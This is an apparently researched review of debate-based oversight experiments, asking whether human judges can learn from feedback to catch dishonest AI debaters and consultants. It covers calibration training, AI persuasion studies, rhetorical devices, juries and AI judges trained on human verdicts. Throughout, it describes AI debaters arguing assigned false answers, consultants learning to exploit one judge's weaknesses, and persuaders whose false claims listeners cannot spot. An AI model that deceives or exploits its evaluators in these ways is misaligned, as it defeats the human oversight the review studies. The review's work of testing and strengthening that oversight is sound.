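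The effect of training depended heavily on what people learned to look for, though. Programmes that taught signs of lying improved the detection of lies by 0.55 standard deviations but did not improve the recognition of truths. Programmes that taught signs of honesty improved the recognition of truths by 0.78 standard deviations and the detection of lies by 0.25. All the honesty programmes dealt with what speakers say, so this subject matter may explain the difference as much as the focus on honesty does.

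Training can shift people's verdicts even when it teaches them nothing useful. Hauch and colleagues describe experiments in which Masip and colleagues taught some participants useless signs of lying and others useless signs of honesty. The first group shifted strongly towards judging people to be lying, and the second towards judging them honest. A feedback session about catching dishonest consultants could shift debate judges' verdicts in the same way, whether or not its advice was good.

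It is less clear whether people learn the habits of individual speakers. Those habits should be easiest to learn when the same person appears both lying and telling the truth. Training was no more effective in the 21 experiments with this design than in the nine where each speaker only lied or only told the truth. But most of these experiments taught general signs of lying, so they are a poor test of what people learn from feedback alone.

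Lie detection is more like consultancy than debate, because the judge hears one speaker and nobody rebuts the lies. The number of trials is similar: each person judged about 20 statements in lie-detection experiments, and each New York University participant had about 22 sessions. But participants in lie-detection experiments usually watched recordings about feelings or events, with no source text to quote and no chance to ask questions. Debates had a source text that could be quoted, and judges could ask questions, so each mistake may have taught them more.

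Recorded speakers also can't adapt, so a sign that exposes a lie once will keep working. In that respect they are more like the GPT-4 consultants than the human consultants.

### Being told the answer and being shown one's record

Psychologists call it outcome feedback when a judge who was 90% confident learns that the verdict was wrong. Calibration feedback covers many verdicts, as when a judge learns that only 30 of their last 40 verdicts at 90% confidence were right. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) also describes environmental feedback, which is information about the task itself, such as which symptoms suggest pneumonia. Correctness feedback in debate experiments is outcome feedback, while most of the advice from the New York University sessions was environmental.

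Benson and Önkal (1992) compared outcome feedback with calibration feedback in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*. Participants forecast the results of football games in four sessions of 55 forecasts each, and received feedback before each of the last three sessions. Outcome feedback had very little effect, but calibration feedback improved calibration and reduced the tendency to give probabilities that were too high.

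The improvement came suddenly, between the second and third sessions, after participants had made 110 forecasts and seen their record twice. They also began using fewer distinct probabilities and rounder ones, so part of what they learned may have been a simpler way to use the scale.

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people far more practice, with 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions. After each session, participants saw a graph of their own calibration and discussed it with the researchers for five to ten minutes. Nearly all the improvement came after the first discussion. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others.

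Some of the trainees returned three months to a year later for a follow-up study, *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980). It compared them with untrained people and with eight experts on probability judgement, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves. Everyone answered the same 500 two-choice questions.

| Group | People | Correct | Average confidence minus accuracy | Answers given with 100% confidence | Correct at 100% confidence |
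|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12 | 68% | +6 points | 22% | 85% |
| Trained | 15 | 67% | −3 points | 10% | 96% |
| Experts | 8 | 75% | −7 points | 8% | 97% |

The trained group knew no more than the untrained group but was much less likely to claim certainty and be wrong. The New York University judges were also too sure of their most confident verdicts. The experts had read about overconfidence and apparently overcorrected for it.

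The researchers never told the trainees who had 11 sessions the correct answer to any question. People can therefore learn to state better probabilities without finding out which of their answers were wrong. Computing the calibration record still requires an answer key, but not immediately after each verdict, so calibration feedback would suit a debate programme in which answers arrive late and in batches.

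### The limits of calibration training

In the follow-up study, people also lowered their confidence too little when questions became harder. The trainees' average confidence fell only 30% as much as their accuracy. The figure was 37% for the untrained group, so training had not helped with this. Even for the experts, it was only 60%. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warn that the trainees may have looked well calibrated because the test happened to be about as hard as their training questions.

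Debate judges could have the same problem. Suppose judges learn to report 84% confidence on average, which matches their accuracy, and then move to harder debates where they are right 64% of the time. If they reacted as the trainees did, their average confidence would fall by six points, to 78%, and they would be overconfident by 14 points.

Better calibration also doesn't make people better at choosing the right answer. Stone and Opel gave one group of participants feedback on their art history judgments and another group information about art history. Performance feedback reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Information about the subject improved discrimination but made people more overconfident. Similarly, teaching judges how dishonest consultants argue could improve their verdicts but make them overconfident, unless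 they also see how often their own verdicts are right.

Training may simply lower people's confidence in all their judgments. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) tested a commercial course that takes three to four hours and includes repeated tests with outcome and performance feedback. Before and after the course, 70 Canadian intelligence analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions about city populations. For 20 more questions, they gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right figure.

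The analysts' ranges were too narrow at first and became better calibrated. But the analysts started out underconfident on the true-or-false questions and became more so. Those who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made the analysts less confident without making them better at recognising when they were right. Debate judges also choose between two answers, so a course like this might have helped the overconfident New York University judges but harmed Khan's judges, who were already underconfident in debates.

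### What outcome feedback can do over a longer period

Some evidence does favor outcome feedback. Kelly and Mandel cite several studies in which it improved calibration, including one by Du and colleagues in which adding performance feedback brought no further benefit. They also point out that weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players learn outcomes quickly and are very well calibrated. These people have usually seen far more outcomes than judges in a debate experiment, and some may have been good at judging probabilities from the start.

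There is also a theoretical reason to tell judges the outcomes. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) show that a person who judges a series of similar events without learning the results can expect to be well calibrated only if they regard the events as independent.

Debates with the same debater are often not independent. Suppose a judge thinks it equally likely that they can see through a particular debater, and will be right 90% of the time, or that they can't, and will be right 50% of the time. Their confidence in each verdict should then be 70%. Without feedback, they will keep reporting 70%, although their actual accuracy will be either 90% or 50%. Feedback lets them gradually learn which it is, but only for that debater.

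Geopolitical forecasting tournaments provide evidence from more realistic conditions. Participants give probabilities for political events, and the organisers score these forecasts once the outcomes are known. Kelly and Mandel cite work by Mellers and colleagues on these tournaments as part of the evidence that performance feedback can improve calibration. In a related study, Moore and colleagues found that forecasters whose training included performance feedback were better calibrated, mainly because they were less overconfident. The training also had other parts, so feedback may not be the only cause of the improvement.

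*Developing expert political judgment*, another study of the tournaments, lists weaknesses in earlier research on training. Many experiments used students who had little reason to master the task, gave them only brief instruction and ended after a single session, so researchers could not tell whether the gains would last.

Brief training can have some effect over several weeks. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* describes a tournament in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of training modestly improved calibration and Brier scores. The researchers statistically compared similar students instead of assigning the training at random, so the evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison would provide.

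In calibration experiments, as in debate judging, people often choose between two answers and state a probability. The biggest difference is the number of trials. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees answered 200 questions before their first feedback, about nine times as many as the average New York University participant judged in all. A single judge's record from a debate experiment would therefore be very noisy. Researchers could show judges the whole group's record instead, but this could mislead anyone whose bias differed from the average.

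Judges answering general-knowledge questions also have nobody trying to persuade them. A debater can see the judge's probabilities after each round and try to raise the one for their own side, so judges who are well calibrated about city populations could still be overconfident after a persuasive debate. An opponent can counter this by exposing a weak argument before the judge becomes too sure of it.

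### Learning to read an AI's confidence

People learned much faster in an experiment on AI advice reported in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026). On each of 50 trials, 200 participants watched an animation of coloured dots for one second. They then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence, and judged whether the answer was right. They found out immediately whether their judgement was correct.

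Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. The AI was right half the time, so always trusting it would have scored 50%. Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the AI. In the standard version, confidence above 50% usually meant that the AI was right. The overconfident version reported higher confidence throughout, so people needed to distrust it when its confidence was below about 75%. For the underconfident version, that threshold was about 25%. In the reversed version, high confidence usually meant that the AI was wrong.

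| AI's confidence | Accuracy in trials 1–10 | Accuracy in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Half the participants finished the whole experiment in about nine minutes or less. Participants became better at telling the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones, not just more sceptical. With the standard AI, the share of correct answers they believed rose from 72% to 90%, and the share of wrong answers they believed fell from 48% to 18%. Their sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.6 to 2.2, while their criterion, or overall tendency to believe the AI, hardly changed.

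This experiment had no control group without feedback, but participants could hardly have discovered the pattern except through feedback. Practice at watching the dots could not have revealed it, and nothing on the screen showed whether the AI was right until the feedback appeared.

Feedback probably worked so well because participants knew which cue to use. The AI's confidence was a single number shown on every trial, and someone who used it perfectly would have been right 97% of the time. Signs of lying, by contrast, are weak, varied and easy to miss. Written debates are probably between these two cases in difficulty, since the text contains useful evidence but the judge has to work out which parts matter.

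### How people updated, and where they failed

Li and Steyvers fitted a mathematical model to the participants' choices. It describes how a person translates the AI's confidence, c, into their own belief, v, that the AI is right:

log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

Here b is baseline trust, and w is how strongly the person responds to the AI's confidence. After each trial, the person compares v with the outcome, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. They adjust b by a fraction of the difference. They adjust w in a similar way, but by more when the AI's confidence was far from 50%.

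For example, participants who met the overconfident AI started with b at about 0.62, so when it reported 50% confidence, they believed it had a 65% chance of being right. If it then turned out to be wrong, the difference between the outcome and their belief was −0.65. The estimated learning rate after errors was 0.46, so b fell by 0.30 and their belief at 50% confidence dropped to 58%. By the end of the experiment, the average b was −1.9, which corresponds to a belief of 13% at the same reported confidence.

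The reversed AI was the hardest to learn. Li and Steyvers classed participants as non-learners if their accuracy over the last 20 trials was 60% or less. Non-learners made up 44% of the reversed condition and less than 15% of each of the others. Both learners and non-learners began by assuming that high confidence was a good sign. The learners came to treat it as a bad sign, while the non-learners came to more or less ignore it.

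Learners and non-learners differed mainly in how they reacted to the AI's mistakes. When it was wrong, learners changed their response to its confidence about 30 times as fast as non-learners. Both groups adjusted their baseline trust at similar rates. Many people could therefore learn from feedback how much to trust the AI, but not that a sign they relied on meant the opposite of what they thought. A debate judge who takes frequent quoting as a sign of honesty could have the same difficulty with a debater who quotes most when lying.

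### When the AI changes

People who use an AI repeatedly form expectations about when it will be right, and these can become outdated when the developer updates the AI. Li and Steyvers cite 2019 work by Bansal and colleagues on such expectations, or mental models. Li and Steyvers did not switch anyone to a different AI after training, but their model can be used to estimate the effect of a switch.

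The table assumes that people keep the average values of b and w they had learned by trial 50. The first row, which involves no change, is a check on the method, and its estimate matches the accuracy Li and Steyvers observed.

| AI during training | AI afterwards | Estimated accuracy just after the change | Observed late accuracy of people trained on the second AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Overconfident | 87% | 87% |
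| Overconfident | Standard | 82% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Underconfident | 60% | 88% |
| Standard | Reversed | 11% | 69% |

The AI is no less useful after any of these changes, because its confidence always carries the same amount of information. But people who moved from the overconfident AI to the underconfident one would do no better than beginners, who were right 62% of the time in their first ten trials. People who moved from the standard AI to the reversed one would do much worse than beginners. They could probably relearn if they kept getting feedback, but otherwise they might never notice the change.

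Telling people how reliable an AI is in general may not stop them from trusting its wrong answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that GPT-4 was usually but not always correct. In one study, participants researched its answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

In another of their studies, 192 people answered difficult questions after a conversation with GPT-4, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading those arguments improved accuracy on questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, but not overall. As in double consultancy, the two sides did not reply to each other.

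Li and Steyvers's task resembles consultancy in that a single source is right half the time and the judge learns the truth after each decision. But the AI gave no arguments, didn't adapt to the participants and had no opponent. Participants also completed 50 cases in minutes, which they couldn't have done if they had to read debates. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when the correct answer arrives late or not at all.

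## Whether human judges can keep pace with stronger AI debaters

A more capable AI model lies more convincingly when assigned the wrong answer, but it also finds better evidence and sharper replies when assigned the right one. A judge's accuracy depends on how much more persuasive the honest debater is than the dishonest one, so judges would need to improve only if dishonest debaters gained more than honest ones as models advanced.

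### Accuracy as a gap between two ratings

Khan and colleagues measured this difference with Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players by their wins and losses. A debater wins when the judge picks its answer. The researchers gave each model one rating for arguing correct answers and another for arguing incorrect ones. When the same model argues both sides, the ratings imply

accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

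where the gap is the honest rating minus the dishonest one. Accuracy is 50% when there is no gap, 76% when the gap is about 200 points, and 88% when it is about 346. Adding 100 points to both ratings changes nothing.

In debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo, an AI judge was right 76% of the time and people were right 88% of the time. The debaters' ratings therefore depend on who is judging, and the gap between the two debaters' ratings was 146 points wider for people than for the AI judge. Learning can help a judge only by widening this gap. A judge who becomes equally sceptical of both debaters lowers both ratings without becoming more accurate.

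The table shows how accuracy would change if the gap grew or shrank.

| Change in the gap | Judge who starts at 76% | Judge who starts at 88% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 points narrower | 50% | 70% |
| 100 points narrower | 64% | 80% |
| 100 points wider | 85% | 93% |
| 200 points wider | 91% | 96% |

Khan's judges had limited room to improve. Eliminating every mistake for which the judge was at least partly at fault would have raised their accuracy in debates from 88% to about 92%, a gain of 78 Elo points. If a new model then improved by 100 Elo points more at lying than at telling the truth, their accuracy would fall to about 87%, slightly below the original 88%.

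A single gap also hides differences between questions. Suppose the honest debater leads by 500 points on nine questions in ten and trails by 200 on the tenth. Overall accuracy is still about 88%, but the judge is wrong three times in four on those harder questions. Obfuscated arguments, where a dishonest debater's reasoning is too tangled to rebut briefly, could produce this pattern.

### Evidence that stronger debaters help judges

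In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the gap grew as debaters became more persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo judged a tournament between 20 debaters, made by combining several language models with different ways of improving their arguments. Debaters with higher overall ratings had a larger advantage when arguing for the correct answer. On a separate set of questions, debates between copies of the higher-rated debaters also produced more accurate verdicts. In consultancy, accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive.

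The researchers tested this with human judges in their last experiment by replacing GPT-4-Turbo, which AI judges had rated 141, with Claude 2.1 (79) and GPT-3.5 (−60). The human judges had the most practice by then but were less accurate than in any of the earlier debates with GPT-4 models. They also found the weaker models less persuasive as consultants. A stronger model was therefore riskier as a lone consultant but more useful when debating another strong model.

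However, the ratings did not predict human verdicts well. Human judges did about equally well with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, even though AI judges had rated the two models 139 points apart. Khan and colleagues concluded that people and AI models find different things persuasive, so a gap that widens with AI judges may not widen as much with human judges.

Some of the honest debaters' advantage may also have come from the models' reluctance to lie. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters often conceded when assigned the wrong answer. They reduced the problem by rewriting the prompts and using the most tempting wrong answers, but the models' developers had still trained them to be honest. The advantage might be much smaller with a model that lies readily.

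The New York University group addressed part of this concern in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* by training debaters to win. They first fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on earlier debates. They then had it debate itself, writing two versions of each speech. For each version, they estimated how confident the judge would be in the debater's answer at the end of the debate. They trained the model to favor the more persuasive version, whether or not the answer was correct. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, stayed the same throughout.

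By the end of training, the debater beat its untrained starting version in 82.5% of matches, and the judge's accuracy had risen by four percentage points. The test used 433 questions, and the rise in accuracy was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.000001). Neither the debaters' reward nor the judge depended on an answer key during training.

Winning 82.5% of matches corresponds to a gain of about 270 Elo points. Judge accuracy averaged 77% over the course of training, and a four-point rise around that level widens the Elo gap between arguing for the correct answer and arguing for the incorrect one by only about 40 points. The comparison is rough because each match combined two debates with the sides swapped, but most of the debater's new skill seems to have helped it equally on both sides.

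The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than the version they started from, which gave the judge more evidence. The researchers also trained consultants, who quoted less and repeated themselves more. The debaters' win rates under the original judge and a different AI judge, GPT-4o, had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. The debaters appear to have learned to argue better in general, while the consultants partly learned to exploit one judge's weaknesses.

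In the self-play study, the debaters were much weaker models than the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, and their only advantage was that they could read the story. The study therefore does not show what happens when debaters are more capable than the judge. The judge was as accurate in one-round debates, where neither side could reply, as in two-round debates, so the study also does not show that honest debaters won by exposing lies. The paper describes the trend in Khan and colleagues' results as ambiguous for the strongest debaters, and warns that stronger models might still find strategies that confuse the judge.

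Another test by Khan and colleagues comes closer to the situation of a judge weaker than the debaters. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged debates of up to six rounds between GPT-4-Turbo models. Its accuracy fell significantly after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy held up when it judged the same debates.

### Rhetoric that works for either side

In their detective-story experiment, Liu and colleagues tested whether presentation could sway people when the evidence stayed the same. They used four rhetorical devices: referring back to facts presented at the start, logical fallacies, technical jargon and extra length. For each debate, they rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals to use a device and left the other side's unchanged. The honest debater received the device in half of these debates and the dishonest debater in the other half.

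The devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the individual devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

Using a device gave a debater an advantage of about 64 Elo points, with an interval of roughly 22 to 105. If a dishonest debater gained that much against an honest one who spoke plainly, a judge's accuracy would fall from 88% to about 84%, or to 69% for a judge who started at 76%. If both debaters used devices equally well, the effects would cancel out. Liu and colleagues estimate one average effect for both sides in their main analysis, so it doesn't show whether devices help dishonest debaters more.

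Judges who said they were familiar with the device in their debate were just as likely to follow it as judges who were not. Experience judging debates did not reliably help either. Judges also had trouble recognising when a device was present. They reported biased arguments in 55% of the debates that contained a device and in 49% of those that did not.

The 88 judges who correctly identified which side used a rhetorical device chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. But the two groups were about equally accurate, at 52% and 51%. Honest debaters used devices as often as dishonest ones, so distrusting whoever used them led judges to reject true answers as well as false ones. Training people to spot rhetoric could have the same result unless it also taught them to assess the evidence.

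Judges who explained their verdicts by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for judges who gave other explanations. Citing physical evidence might be worth teaching, although its advantage varied greatly between stories. In a story about a diamond necklace, 85% of those who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of those who did not. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who cited other kinds of evidence did better than those who cited physical evidence.

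People remained vulnerable even after brief training in a practice round, where feedback explained how to compare the two sides' evidence. A few dozen debates with feedback might have helped more.

The study's finding that judges did much better when the honest debater spoke first is also questionable, because the speaking order was the same in every debate about a given story. The comparison is between two stories in which the honest debater went first and two in which the dishonest debater did, and the second pair may have been harder.

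Changing the debate rules may protect judges more reliably than teaching them about rhetoric. In a test by Khan and colleagues, AI judges were more accurate when debaters could only present quotations than when they could also argue, because arguments gave dishonest debaters more ways to persuade. Removing arguments would also remove most of the rhetorical devices that Liu and colleagues tested, but many questions cannot be settled by quotation.

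### AI persuasion without an opponent

AI models have already outperformed expert human persuaders outside debate. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how far AI models and people, including 56 elite competitive debaters, could change strangers' views on British policy questions. Four of the debaters were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours each and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000, but AI models still moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than they did.

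The researchers then coached 43 of these debaters over two four-hour sessions. The debaters practised against the AI, saw how much each of their conversations had persuaded the listener, and could check what the AI would have written at any point. After the coaching, they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 percentage point, which was not statistically significant. The AI's lead shrank from 6.0 to 4.1 points.

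Hackenburg and colleagues trained the persuaders and not the listeners, who were in the judge's position, so the disappointing result is not direct evidence about whether judges can learn to resist persuasion. The listeners were also giving opinions on policy, and nobody argued the other side.

In the experiment, the AI normally wrote replies of 294 words in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. This suggests that word limits, which debate experiments already use, would remove much of the AI's advantage and give judges more time to consider each claim.

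More worryingly, listeners could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. In a debate, an opponent can point out a false claim, but the judge still has to decide which debater to believe.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that people become harder for an AI to persuade as they gain experience with it. Participants answered ten quiz questions while either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human tried to persuade them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the correct or the incorrect answer.

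| Persuader | Correct advice followed | Incorrect advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 46% |
| Human | 85% | 35% |

On the first question, participants followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than human persuaders. This lead fell by about one point per question, which would leave about four points by the tenth. Human persuaders' success hardly changed. The researchers suggest that people complied less once they found the AI unreliable, perhaps because it gave some advice they knew to be wrong. People may also have grown tired of its style.

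The decline may not mean that participants became more accurate. The trend combines good and bad advice, and participants who had simply become more sceptical would have rejected both more often. Over the whole quiz, Claude's advantage seems to come mostly from participants trusting it more. When the percentages in the table are treated as signal-detection data, participants distinguished good advice from bad about equally well for both persuaders (a sensitivity of 1.3 for Claude and 1.4 for people), but were more inclined to believe Claude (a criterion of −0.55 compared with −0.33). These figures are approximate, since participants sometimes agreed with a persuader only because they already knew the answer.

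### What limits learning

Judging debates is slow. Khan and colleagues' judges spent more than a thousand hours on 6,476 judgements, or more than nine minutes each. A judge needs to make about 100 highly confident judgements to learn reliably whether he or she is overconfident. If two thirds of a judge's judgements were that confident, reaching 100 would take 150 debates and about 23 hours.

At three hours a week, those 23 hours would take nearly two months. If a new model replaced the old debater before then, cues specific to the old model, like those judges found for GPT-4, might stop working just as the judge had enough experience to use them. General habits such as checking a quotation's context should last longer, but a judge would still need some debates with the new model to find out whether they were enough.

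Feedback also requires questions with known answers, which are least common where supervision matters most. A supervisor has less need for debate when experts can settle a question or a computer can check the answer. Judges would therefore train mainly on questions that people can already answer, then judge debates about questions that people cannot. Even if their skill carried over, they might be overconfident, since people tend to lower their confidence too little when questions become harder.

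Some correct answers become known only after the debate, as when a forecast comes true or fails. Later experiments may also settle a scientific dispute. Supervisors could then show judges how often their verdicts were right, but the developer may have replaced the debaters by then. The delay is a bigger problem for learning to recognize a current model's deceptive arguments than for calibration, which people can learn from a batch of old verdicts.

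Supervisors could also give judges feedback based on what other judges decided. If a group is usually right, its verdict could substitute for the answer key. But each judge could also learn the group's shared mistakes. A dishonest debater who found an argument that fooled most people would then become harder to catch, because the feedback would mark the few judges who saw through it as wrong.

### Letting judges abstain

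Judges could give a verdict only when they are confident and refer the other questions for further checks. In Khan and colleagues' static debates, the more confident 65% of verdicts were right 94% of the time, and the remaining verdicts must have been right only about 77% of the time. Abstaining on those would leave about a third of the questions unanswered, but the error rate on the rest would be half the rate across all verdicts.

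This works only if confidence reflects accuracy. In the detective-story debates by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. More confident judges were also slightly more likely to choose the side using a rhetorical device. Carro's novices were more accurate when confident, so the problem is not simply a lack of practice. The detective stories were difficult, and the evidence could support either suspect.

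A strong dishonest debater would also try to make judges confidently wrong, since an unsure judge would abstain. So supervisors would need to keep checking the threshold on questions with known answers. That takes far fewer labelled debates than training does. If confident verdicts are right 94% of the time, about 87 of them would be enough to estimate that accuracy to within five percentage points. Supervisors could pool verdicts from many judges and repeat the check whenever the debaters changed.

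### Juries

Combining several people's verdicts can correct individual mistakes without training anyone. Khan and colleagues had four to eight judgements for each question in each format, and tried several ways of pooling them. The best methods gave more weight to confident judges and raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. The main test had only 47 questions, so at 98% the pooled verdict was wrong on about one.

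If five judges were each right 88% of the time and made independent mistakes, a simple majority would be right 98.6% of the time. The actual results were a little lower even with weighting, which suggests that judges shared some mistakes. Khan and colleagues could not tell how much pooling had corrected judges' errors and how much it had made up for weak arguments by honest debaters.

A jury does worse than a single judge when most people fall for the same wrong argument. In the detective-story experiment, only 29% of judges chose the right suspect in a story called "The Missing Briefcase". If five such judges voted independently, the majority would be right only 15% of the time. The jury would also look confident in its mistake because most of its members would agree. Supervisors should look for jurors who make different kinds of mistakes, and treat agreement as weaker evidence when all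 the jurors had the same training.

Juries also use more of the judges' time, which is the scarcest resource. Six people who judge one debate together could have judged six debates separately, so a supervisor might reserve juries for important questions or for those where a first judge was unsure.

### AI judges trained on human verdicts

Coached human judges could also help train an AI judge, which could assess far more debates than people can. This would ease the shortage of labelled debates, because the AI judge could learn from all the human judges' verdicts. Developers could also retrain it when new debaters became available.

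As a first step in this direction, the self-play researchers fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts from the experiments by Michael and by Khan. Before training, the model agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although only half of them were honest. After training, it was more accurate and better calibrated on debates and consultancies set aside for testing. This judge's accuracy then rose as the debaters trained against it.

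AI judges can also learn from very few examples. Khan and colleagues put up to four human debates, each marked with the correct answer, into GPT-4-Turbo's prompt, and its accuracy rose by six percentage points. More examples did not raise accuracy further and sometimes reduced it. Choosing debates that people had misjudged worked no better than choosing at random. The model may have learned more about what the task required than about particular tricks.

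However, an AI judge trained on human verdicts can inherit human weaknesses. If people favour jargon or trust the first speaker, the model will learn to do the same, and debaters who practise against it will learn to exploit these biases. Training the judge on correct answers instead would avoid copying these mistakes, but would again require an answer key.

Differences between the AI judge and the people it represents could also cause problems. Khan and colleagues normally used GPT-4-Turbo both to choose the debaters' most persuasive drafts and to judge the debates. When GPT-4-Base chose the drafts instead, the judge became less accurate. Debaters who practised against an AI judge might likewise produce arguments that helped people less, especially if the people had kept learning since the AI judge was trained.

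The self-play study did not test whether the trained debaters also made human judges more accurate, even though the system is supposed to represent human judgement. Researchers could test this directly by having people judge debates from before and after the training, without telling them which were which. Repeating the test with each new generation of debaters, on questions with known answers, would show whether it was becoming easier or harder for people to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones.
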